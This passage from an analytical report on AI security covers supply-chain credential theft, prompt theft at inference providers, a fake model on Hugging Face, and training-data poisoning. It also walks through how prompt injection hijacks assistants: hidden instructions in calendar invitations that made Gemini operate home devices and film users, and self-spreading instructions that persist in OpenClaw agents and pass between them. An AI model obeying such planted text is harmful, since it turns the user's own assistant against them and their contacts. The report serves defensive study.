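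The widely repeated figure of about 434,000 affected pipelines, the automated systems that build and release software, also seems to be a misreading. Willing (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*, attributes it to the security firm CloudSEK. But eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, counted 433,909 files in the archive. Of these, 118,829 were data dumps from pipelines, and a single organisation can produce thousands of such dumps.

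A file in the archive shows whose machine the malware read, but it doesn't show that anyone used the keys found there. Police count fewer organisations across the whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) gives the Australian Federal Police's estimate of more than 1,000 organisations, 500,000 stolen credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The police put the worldwide cost of repairs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

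Attackers also stole data from at least one public body. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that they had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. TeamPCP used AI software mostly as a convenient route to ordinary secrets, and AI keys were a fairly small share of what it stole. OpenAI keys appeared in the records of 157 organisations, about 7% of those SOCRadar examined, while keys to Amazon's cloud, AWS, appeared for 321.

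### TeamPCP and its partners

Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, says TeamPCP appeared in late 2025 and planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools. The group's malware in one programming tool steals credentials from the people who use it. Some of those people publish tools of their own, which the group can then tamper with in the same way. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, it tampered with a package from the telecoms company Telnyx.

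In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers profited from stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Akamai (2026) notes that the ransomware group Vect had announced such a partnership. By September the attackers were also selling access to AI tools to other criminals, according to a later Google report that Infosecurity Magazine (2026) summarises.

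On 26 August, Australian police working with the FBI arrested two men, aged 21 and 23. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that police allege both were "principal participants" who were paid in cryptocurrency. No court has yet tested those allegations. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, quoted by Help Net Security, thinks the group was neither a state actor nor especially sophisticated, but was quick to use techniques that others had published. If he is right, that is worrying, because an attack on this scale did not need a state's budget or rare skill.

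*Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, 24tv.ua's retelling of an Ars Technica story, reports that a Google analyst spent months winning a hacker's trust and got into a private chat with about 12 key members. The analyst found a server full of stolen credentials, and Google sent cloud companies hundreds of warnings so that they could cancel the credentials. In April another gang, ShinyHunters, quarrelled with TeamPCP over money and gave its chat logs to the police.

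The arrests may not stop attacks of this kind. Someone published the source code of the group's self-spreading malware in May, and Google expects others to copy the method. The malware can also now take publishing tokens from the memory of the machine that prepares a release, so a tampered package passes automated checks of where it came from. LiteLLM's developers have since moved towards credentials that expire quickly. This prevents a thief from using them later, but offers less protection against one who is already inside the machine when it publishes.

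### Stolen prompts at three inference providers

A prompt often passes through several companies before it reaches a model. A business may send it to OpenRouter, a model marketplace, which forwards it to one of many inference providers. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested whether such firms keep prompts secret. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), Dragos sent about two million prompts containing bait, such as web links and access keys. Each piece of bait appeared in only one place, so if anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

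The bait exposed break-ins at three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos contacted them. The earliest began in mid-July, about four months before the November disclosure. In the largest, a thief copied every request that arrived during several short periods in late October. Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model because the provider rejected them, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Real customers' prompts travelled the same way, and Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied those too.

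Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which the provider promises not to store them. The providers may have meant to keep that promise, but it doesn't stop an intruder from making a separate copy. OpenRouter removed the three providers from its platform and notified every customer who might have been affected. It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer their models. These steps protect future prompts but can't recover the stolen ones. OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems.

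Dragos also found prompts leaking without any break-in. Some sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and recorded whatever customers sent. One person, using a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked not to be collected or stored. An automatic system that fetches every link could explain some of this, but not why another program later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, and only in prompts sent to that laboratory's models.

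The laboratory also received prompts that customers had sent to American hosting firms, because those firms resold its models. The usual advice to run a Chinese model through a provider in one's own country therefore works only if the provider runs the weights on its own machines and doesn't forward requests abroad without telling customers. Customers can't tell from the answers where the model is running, so they have to ask the provider or write the condition into the contract.

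There were at least three break-ins. The method detects only thieves who open a link or try a key, so it would have missed someone who copied the prompts and only read them. The late-October thief tested some keys within hours and sent tens of thousands of requests to AWS, which looks more like a criminal hunting for accounts to exploit than a spy trying to stay hidden. One attacker, who seems to have broken into two of the providers, also used ARTEX, the framework that American officials connect with suspected Chinese break-ins at federal agencies. Using the same tool is weak evidence that the attackers are the same, and this one used it only to check that stolen keys still worked.

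### What a spy could learn from prompts

Suppose an official at a trade ministry asks a chatbot to shorten a negotiating brief. Her prompt includes the whole brief, perhaps weeks before the talks. Her next questions show which arguments she thinks are weak and how much she might concede. An intelligence service that stole her prompts would learn the ministry's doubts as well as the official position it could get from the final document.

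Programmers' prompts can contain private code, descriptions of unfixed flaws and sometimes working passwords. Agents may reveal even more, because they gather files and e-mails and send them to the model without asking the user about each one. Most of this material is dull, and until recently there would have been too much of it for spies to read. But a spy agency can now have a language model search millions of stolen prompts for mentions of a company, a person or a weapons project.

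Spreading requests across many providers helps less than it seems. If a ministry sends 300 requests about one confidential project, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing through a compromised provider, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a long conversation, each new request usually includes the earlier messages, so one intercepted request near the end may contain most of the discussion.

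### A fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

Attackers can also imitate a trusted supplier, which is easier than breaking into one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information from text. A copycat that copied OpenAI's description word for word soon appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers told users to run a setup program, which on Windows installed malware that took screenshots and stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

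The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before the site disabled it. Researchers suspect that the attackers inflated both numbers to make the fake look trustworthy. Even an accurate download count would overstate the harm, because the files did nothing until the user ran the program. The number of victims could be a small fraction of 244,000, and no public data supports a better estimate.

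The security company HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar loader, some named after Qwen and DeepSeek models. A server used in the attack also distributed a different program, which contacted a machine used in an earlier campaign. That campaign spread malware that researchers attribute only to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer calls the campaigns "possibly linked". The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because criminals often rent or share servers.

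In this case the malicious code was in the program that loads the model, so inspecting the weights for backdoors or testing the model's answers would not have revealed it. A user needed to check who had published the files, and the fake account's name was visibly different from OpenAI's.

### State espionage against AI research

The clearest evidence of state involvement concerns research. In its September 2026 report, Google described a Chinese state group, which it calls UNC6508, that targets unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Proofpoint traced a phishing campaign to another group aligned with China. The campaign had targeted AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms since at least April 2025. These targets suggest interest in American AI policy as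 well as in the technology.

Universities and law firms are sensible targets for spies because they hold drafts, experimental results and confidential advice but usually spend much less on security than a leading AI company does. Outsiders can also get some information without breaking in. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send millions of queries to Claude, whose answers can help train a cheaper model. This broke Anthropic's rules, but the laboratories got only what Claude gave to any customer, not Claude's weights.

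This account is probably one-sided. Google and Proofpoint are American companies, and their investigators mostly see their own customers and users. American agencies also have reason to want Chinese AI research, but American security firms are less likely to catch them or publish what they find.

### The SolarWinds precedent

None of these reports shows a state tampering with a widely used AI library, but a state has tampered with ordinary software in the same way. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, the American company SolarWinds' program for managing large organisations' networks. (In ordinary software, a backdoor is a hidden way in.) The United States formally blamed the SVR in April 2021, and Russia denied it.

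| | SolarWinds, 2020 | LiteLLM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Russian intelligence, according to the US government | TeamPCP, a criminal group |
| Reach | About 18,000 customers installed the update | More than 119,000 downloads |
| Time until discovery | More than eight months | 1 hour and 19 minutes to the first report |
| Use of the access | Further intrusion into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies | Collected every secret the malware could find |

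The Russian officers ignored more than 99% of the organisations they could have entered. Each further intrusion risked exposing the whole operation, so they kept to the most valuable targets. TeamPCP wanted as many credentials as possible before anyone noticed, which partly explains why its attack was so short. Advice drawn only from the LiteLLM case, such as waiting three days to install an update, would therefore fail against a patient state whose backdoor stays quiet for months.

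An AI library such as LiteLLM would be an attractive target for a patient attacker because, depending on how an organisation has set it up, it can have access to every prompt and answer. A spy who controlled it could read both for months without needing to steal any passwords, and could also change the answers for chosen users without touching the model.

North Korea falls on both sides of this comparison, because its government hackers also steal to raise money. Security researchers have attributed the 2026 compromise of axios, a popular JavaScript library, to North Korea. If they are right, a single attack can serve both profit and state purposes. So an organisation that finds malware in a library can't assume that an attacker who steals cryptocurrency has no interest in its secrets.

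### What criminals gain, and who might buy it

The events of 2026 support Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have little reason to corrupt a model. TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM's code to steal credentials, and there is no sign that it tried to change any model's output. But criminals had plenty of reason to attack AI systems in other ways. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the second quarter of 2026 several extortion gangs stole companies' models, prompts and source code and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. The victims included healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe.

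Stolen access could also end up with governments. The TeamPCP customers Google has identified are other criminals, and no sale to a state has been documented, but one would be easy to arrange. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign, and a seller there could hardly tell whether a buyer worked for an intelligence service. The records SOCRadar examined included eight .gov domains, so a government buyer would find at least a few targets of interest. Buying access also spares a state the risk of using one of its own zero-days, and investigators who found the original break-in would blame the criminals.

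How much a state would pay depends on how quickly the victims react. Replacing a key makes the stolen copy worthless, and Google's warnings to cloud companies presumably made many of the stolen keys useless. Yet Aqua replaced its keys within days of the first theft, and TeamPCP still got in. A Chinese buyer might also use a key more than once, because Chinese state groups share tools and sometimes access with one another, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Code and documents keep their value even longer, since replacing a password doesn't affect files that have already been copied.

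## Hijacked assistants: the Gemini calendar attack and self-spreading instructions

The thieves in the LiteLLM and hosting cases broke into suppliers to reach secrets belonging to the suppliers' customers. Prompt injection can make such a break-in unnecessary. The attacker plants instructions in an e-mail or calendar invitation, and the victim's own assistant can then collect the secrets and send them out. An assistant that can send messages could also pass the instructions on to other people's assistants, so an attack on one person could spread to many.

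### One stream of text

A language model takes its commands in ordinary language, the same form as the documents it reads. Rescorla explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that the user's request and the document reach the model as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the two, but nothing forces the model to respect them. If a letter says "delete every file", the model may treat that as a command, while a word processor would only display it, because its commands come from menus and keys.

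Developers also train models to follow the user's instructions over any in a document. This usually works, but training only makes a response more or less likely, so an attacker can keep changing the wording until one version succeeds. According to Rescorla, nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection reliably, and it may be impossible with current kinds of model. The alternative is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what an assistant is allowed to do. Such limits can stop a hijacked assistant from forwarding e-mail, but not from writing a slanted summary.

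People may not be able to see planted text if it is in white letters on a white background, tiny type or a file's hidden data fields. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), which lists these hiding places, also describes two attempts to influence AI systems in court cases. In Brazil, a court's system detected and blocked a hidden instruction to examine a petition only superficially. The court fined two lawyers about $16,000, though both deny planting the text, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Biała czcionka na białym tle pułapką na prawnika*. In Connecticut, a man without a lawyer hid an instruction for any AI reviewer to agree with him, and lost his right to file documents electronically. The court said it did not use AI to review filings. Both attempts failed, but neither took technical skill, so almost anyone with a grievance could try this kind of attack.

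### A calendar invitation that opened a window

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants on the web and on phones. The researchers used only their own accounts, and in most tests they sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions took effect only when the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, which made it read the title. The attacker needed the victim's e-mail address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Users can restrict invitations to known senders, but this would not block a colleague or a former partner.

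Gemini's main model plans each task and gives parts of it to separate agents for the calendar, e-mail, home appliances and phone apps. Google had barred these agents from starting one another, but the calendar agent returned the invitation's title to the main model, which could start any of them. Text in the title could therefore make the home appliance agent operate a window in the user's home.

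The researchers got the assistant to read out abuse, recommend an investment the attacker chose and delete a meeting. On Android phones, it opened web pages that revealed the user's approximate location or started a download, and joined a Zoom call that showed the user on camera. It also sent the titles of six meetings and the subject line of an email to an outside server. In the home, it turned on the lights and boiler and opened the windows.

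The paper lists 14 attacks but does not demonstrate all of them in the same way. It relies on another researcher's earlier work for planting lasting disinformation in Gemini's memory, and it outlines a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim, without showing one spread.

### How the researchers rated the danger

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method that carmakers use to assess security risks. It combines the severity of an attack's worst effect with a likelihood score, which is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks scored 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 2 for needing modest skill, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for requiring only an e-mail address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare and 2 for depending on something users do often. The average is 2.5, above the method's threshold of 2.4 for "very likely".

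The researchers rated four attacks critical: filming the user, opening the windows, stealing emails and the worm. They rated two more very high, four high, three medium and one low. They reported that 73% of the threats were high or worse, but these ratings give ten out of 14, or 71%.

"Very likely" here means easy to carry out, not common. A burglar could use the window attack only against the few people whose motorised windows are connected to Gemini. The rating for stolen e-mails also assumes a bigger loss than the subject line taken in the demonstration. But Nassi and colleagues had private individuals in mind, and some effects would be worse for an official. They treated a deleted meeting as a minor nuisance and stolen meeting titles as less serious than stolen e-mails, although a diplomat's meeting titles could reveal a secret negotiation.

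### What Google changed

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google said it had protected all users. It required users to confirm more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and added classifiers that look for malicious instructions in incoming material. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and said its defences held, but the paper contains no independent test of those defences.

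Nassi and colleagues estimated that a full set of defences, partly different from Google's, would reduce every attack to medium risk or below. They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. These assumptions give an average likelihood score of 1.17, which counts as "unlikely" but is just under the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely". If preparation took less than a month, the average would rise to 1.33 and the most damaging attacks would return to high risk. Such fast preparation is plausible, since developers already have AI systems that generate attacks automatically, and criminals could build their own.

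Confirmations have a weakness too. A user who approves twenty harmless actions a day may approve the twenty-first without reading it.

### EchoLeak and attacks outside the laboratory

The Gemini attacks worked only after the user asked the assistant a question. With EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, a single e-mail could make the assistant leak sensitive data before the user had opened the message, as Smith recounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and an expert interviewed by Rzeczpospolita said there was no evidence that criminals had used it.

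Criminals are now developing tools to target AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The e-mails show that someone tried the method, but not that any assistant followed the instructions in them.

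Some assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. In an attack called memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note that can influence answers weeks later. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says most examples so far come from researchers. The attack would suit spying better than quick theft, because nothing suspicious has to keep running on the victim's computer.

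### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish how often prompt injection works against their models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) give results for Anthropic's models. Schneier also includes two competitors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover OpenAI's own tests. Gray Swan, whose results appear in the table, is an outside security firm that works with developers.

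| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test with strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
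| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | Not reported | 16.5% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not reported | 20.0% in 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | 3.77% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own test | 0.21% | Not reported |

Only results from the same test are comparable. Opus 4.6 often failed when it operated a computer through its screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. Results also depend on the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%.

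In the newest results, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8 had failed about 31% of the time in browser tests before safeguards, although Anthropic may not have measured both models under the same conditions. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI's result for Astra needs more caution because the company trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses it in this test, so the score may be less informative about attackers who work differently. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

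Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. Attacks seem to fail almost every time on some tasks and succeed within a few attempts on others.

If 0.2% of the attempts in a test succeed, a message sent to a million users won't necessarily hijack 2,000 of them. Copies of the same model tend to react alike, so most messages would hijack almost nobody, while a rare successful one might hijack a large share of the million. A low average can therefore be reassuring for one user even when there is a serious risk for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

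### OpenClaw and personal agents

Many people use agents with much weaker protection than Google's or Anthropic's. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people run on their own machines, can run commands, edit files, browse the web and exchange messages on more than 50 platforms. By the project's own count, it had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Anyone can publish add-ons for it in a public marketplace, which scans them for malware but doesn't require human review.

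*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious instructions could spread between unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the agent's settings, ran after a restart and spread to the next agent. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The rate was 84% for agents using the Chinese model Minimax-M2.5 and 40% for those using Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models tested. None of the five was from OpenAI or Anthropic. Later versions may do better. GLM-5 failed to resist the attack in 56% of trials, but its successor, GLM-5.2, did well in CAISI's hijacking test.

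Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Models that resisted a stranger's message still tended to follow an add-on's setup instructions. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate, which for DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three attempts.

Once an agent had accepted the instructions, it never removed them, even after five restarts. Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed it on to other agents. A defence that only blocks harmful commands would therefore protect those agents' owners but would not stop the instructions from spreading.

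OpenClaw includes an optional sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the machine, and switching it on stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls enabled. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, and the test took place in a laboratory, so the findings show how exposed OpenClaw users are, not how many have been attacked.

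### From Morris II to AgentWorm

Self-spreading instructions work like a chain letter. A planted message tells an assistant to do something for the attacker and then send the same message to other people. If a recipient's assistant obeys, the cycle repeats.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, a worm that spread between simple e-mail assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes another early study, *Prompt Infection*, in which instructions passed directly between models that exchange messages. The 2026 paper also found that letting an agent read something can be riskier than letting it write something, the reverse of what security engineers usually assume. The danger with ordinary files comes from whoever can change them, but just reading a hostile text can change what a language-model agent does next.

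Zhang and colleagues argue that Morris II ran in simplified settings and stopped spreading once assistants no longer retrieved the poisoned e-mail. Their own worm survived restarts and spread through up to five agents in a row, the most they tested. It reached an average of 4.8 agents through add-ons but only 3.0 through direct messages, because each model slightly reworded the instructions and they gradually became less effective. The rewording also helps the attacker, since a filter that looks for the exact original text would miss the new versions.

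All of these were experiments. Real outbreaks would also depend on how many assistants people use, how often those assistants message each other and how quickly people respond.

### When an outbreak grows

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many new assistants each infected assistant infects:

new infections = contacts messaged × share using a vulnerable assistant × success rate

Suppose each infected assistant messages 10 contacts and the attack works on 15% of vulnerable assistants. If half the contacts use a vulnerable assistant, each infection causes an average of 10 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.75 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. If 80% do, each infection causes 10 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 1.2 new ones, and the outbreak grows. It grows whenever the average is above one, which in this example happens when more than two-thirds of contacts use a vulnerable assistant. These numbers are illustrative and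 don't describe any real assistant.

Starting from 1,000 infected assistants, the first case ends with about 4,000 infections, including the original 1,000. The second passes 32,000 after ten rounds and keeps growing until it starts to run out of new contacts. A small outbreak can die out by chance. At 1.2, a worm that starts from a single assistant dies out about two times in three, so an attacker would want to start from many assistants at once.

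Different measures can reduce each factor. An e-mail company can limit how many messages an assistant sends, or ask the user before it writes to several people. Better training and filters lower the success rate. Using assistants from different developers lowers the vulnerable share. If 80% of contacts use one of four equally popular assistants and only one of the four is vulnerable, the share is 20% and each infection leads to only 0.3 new ones. The same worm would grow if everyone had the vulnerable assistant. A shared dependency is dangerous because wide use of one assistant lets the infection spread as well as increasing the number of possible victims.

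The published success rates can't simply go into this formula, because they are averages over many test attacks. At 0.2%, an infected assistant would have to message more than 500 people for the attack to keep spreading, even if all of them used the vulnerable model. But the one message an attacker finally chooses could work much more often than that until the developer blocks it.

Zhang and colleagues left the vulnerable share out of a similar calculation, in effect assuming that every contact runs OpenClaw. With five contacts per round, they got 4.2 new infections per agent for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. With the share included, the worm would keep spreading only if more than about 24% of contacts were vulnerable for Minimax-M2.5, or 50% for Kimi-K2.5. OpenClaw users make up far less than 24% of an ordinary address book. They may exceed that share in chat groups for OpenClaw users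 or on Moltbook, a social network for agents, so an outbreak could grow quickly there and fade when it reached other people.

### Stopping it from the centre

Worms on home computers persisted because owners didn't install updates, but Google runs Gemini on its own machines and can protect every user with one change. Even if each infected assistant would otherwise infect 4.2 others, blocking the worm for 90% of vulnerable assistants would cut that number to 0.42, and the outbreak would shrink. An e-mail company could also delete copies of the message before any assistant read them.

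Google's handling of the calendar attacks supports this view only in part. Google protected all users without asking them to install anything, but about four months passed between the report and the company's statement. In an emergency, Google could turn off the assistant's access to e-mail within hours, then work on a lasting fix. Users would lose part of the service in the meantime, so an attacker who wanted disruption would still partly succeed.

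How fast defenders must act depends on how often assistants write to one another. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, a worm among agents using Minimax-M2.5 approached its peak after seven or eight rounds. That would give defenders about a working day if each round lasted an hour, or about a week if each lasted a day.

Nobody can patch OpenClaw centrally in the same way, because each owner runs a separate copy. The marketplace could remove a malicious add-on, and the model's supplier could filter some messages, but neither step would clean the agents already infected. Agents that owners clean can catch the worm again unless the vulnerability is fixed. In the same projection, infection among agents using Kimi-K2.5 settled at about 95% if owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, and at 37% if they cleaned half.

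### What a state would gain

Nassi and colleagues had spouses, employers, burglars and obsessive fans in mind as attackers, but an intelligence service could also find their method useful. It doesn't use up a zero-day, and it can reach a private calendar, files and a camera through permissions the user has already granted. Kasabji points out that the attack may involve no malware or stolen password for ordinary security tools to find. It also takes so little skill that investigators could hardly tell a state from an amateur by the method alone.

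Ordinary hacking still has advantages over prompt injection for long-term spying. A backdoor in a network keeps working until someone finds it, but a planted instruction may stop working after the next model update. Prompt injection also usually leaves its text in the victim's mailbox or calendar, where an investigator can read it. A state would probably gain the most by using it against a few well-chosen people, especially if it could poison an assistant's memory and then delete the original message.

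A worm suits sabotage better than spying. It would spread through victims' contacts, including to the attacker's own citizens and allies, and each infection would make discovery more likely. The SolarWinds attackers kept the risk of discovery low by choosing few targets. A government that wanted to disable assistants across a rival's economy might accept both risks, particularly if few of its own people used the same assistants.

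None of the cases here shows a state using hijacked assistants at scale. Researchers carried out the Gemini and OpenClaw attacks, and Underhill's report concerns criminals. This is only weak evidence that states have not used such attacks, because an agency that read a few officials' calendars this way would try to avoid making the victims suspicious.

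## Artists, workers and activists who poison training data

People can poison training data without breaking into any system, because anyone who publishes online has a small influence on what models learn. Artists, gig workers and activists with no say in how companies build AI have begun to use that influence. Some want to protect their own pictures, while others want to wreck AI models.

### Nightshade

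Many illustrators object that companies train image generators on their work without asking or paying. A website can display a do-not-crawl notice, but developers are free to ignore it, and artists can't check whether they do. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a program meant to deter developers from ignoring these notices. It changes a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that distort what a model learns from it. An altered drawing of a dog still looks like a dog and has "dog" in its caption, but a model trained on enough such drawings starts producing cats when users ask for dogs.

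Poisoning works because only a tiny share of a model's training pictures show any one subject, even though the model may train on billions. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of subjects each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker has to outweigh only the unpoisoned pictures of the chosen subject.

The researchers trained one image generator from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pictures each. About 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a subject, and 50 worked 70% to 80% of the time. The damage spread to similar subjects. In one model, 100 altered pictures made 85% of images of the target subject wrong, along with 76% of images of the most closely related subjects. Images of unrelated subjects were wrong 5% of the time, no more often than in a model trained without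 altered pictures.

Poisoning a commercial developer's model would probably take far more than 100 pictures. In the model trained from scratch, the number needed grew with the number of unaltered pictures of the subject and averaged about 2% of them. Dragons and closely related subjects make up 0.104% of the 600-million-picture collection, or 624,000 pictures, so 2% would be about 12,500 altered pictures. Artists might be able to make that many, since people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. But they would have to agree on a subject, and the developer would have to collect their pictures.

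Shan and colleagues also damaged a whole model, Stable Diffusion XL, by poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each. The model then drew even untargeted subjects badly. But the update used only 100,000 unaltered pictures, so the 25,000 poisoned ones made up a fifth of its data. No group of artists could supply a fifth of a large developer's data, so damage to a few subjects is a much more realistic threat than damage to a whole commercial model.

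### Removing the protection

Shan and colleagues tried several existing defences, such as discarding suspicious pictures and writing new captions. Where they measured the attack's success rate, it fell by less than 6 percentage points. Other researchers have since used purpose-built tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes tests with LightShed, a program that estimates what Nightshade added to a picture and subtracts it.

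There is more evidence about Glaze, an earlier program from the same team that tries to stop people from copying an artist's style. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that, in a test on a cartoonist's work, Glaze 2.0 changed the pictures more visibly than the old version but protected them no better against someone who cleaned them first. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to such cleaning methods with version 2.1, which the team said was more resistant.

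This contest favours developers in the long run. Artists can't update copies of their work that others have already downloaded, so developers can clean those copies with tools invented years later.

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because developers would then leave the altered pictures out of training, as the artist wanted. The argument fails if developers clean the pictures and use them anyway. But checking and cleaning billions of pictures costs money, so even an imperfect tool could persuade some developers to buy licences.

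### Poison Fountain

Nightshade's users alter their own pictures. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers, the programs that collect training data, to deliberately corrupted text. The Register reported in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* that it learned of the campaign from someone who works for a major American technology company and asked for anonymity. The claim that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies, which Futurism repeats, rests on this one source.

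*Poison Fountain*, a forum discussion of the project, quotes the start of its statement of purpose, where the organisers agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could threaten humanity. One commenter saw the campaign as a way to press companies to pay for their data, since those that did would get clean text. Another replied that the website simply presents AI as a threat and shows people how to push back. The second reading better fits the organisers' agreement with Hinton. If it is right, a fair payment scheme would not satisfy them.

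Futurism's report appeared about a week after the launch, far too soon for the campaign to have changed a finished model. The number of participating websites would not measure its effect either, because developers may not collect the text or may filter it out. A proper test would be to train two models, identical except that one's training data includes the corrupted text, and compare their answers.

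The Register traces the idea for Poison Fountain to the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, but these give the campaign little support. Souly's models misbehaved only after a trigger, while Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general. To do that, its text would have to compete with all the correct text on the same subjects.

Website owners can also waste unwanted crawlers' resources without publishing falsehoods. The internet company Cloudflare counts more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, nearly 1% of its traffic. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) describes how Cloudflare leads crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages about real but irrelevant science. The company chose real facts to avoid spreading misinformation, though nobody has shown that this works.

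Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, traps crawlers that ignore a site's instructions. Its maker says in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that site owners should fight back even if they fail: "Be indigestible. Grow spikes." It is hard to tell how many sites use Nepenthes, partly because its documentation discourages owners from announcing it.

### How large a group needs to be

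Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculated how much of the training data a group needs to control a model's answers. The members agree on a signal, such as an unusual mark in their résumés, and pair it with a target answer, such as "database administrator". They succeed when the trained model gives that answer for résumés with the mark. If the model makes the best possible use of its data, the theorem guarantees a minimum rate of success:

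guaranteed success = 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

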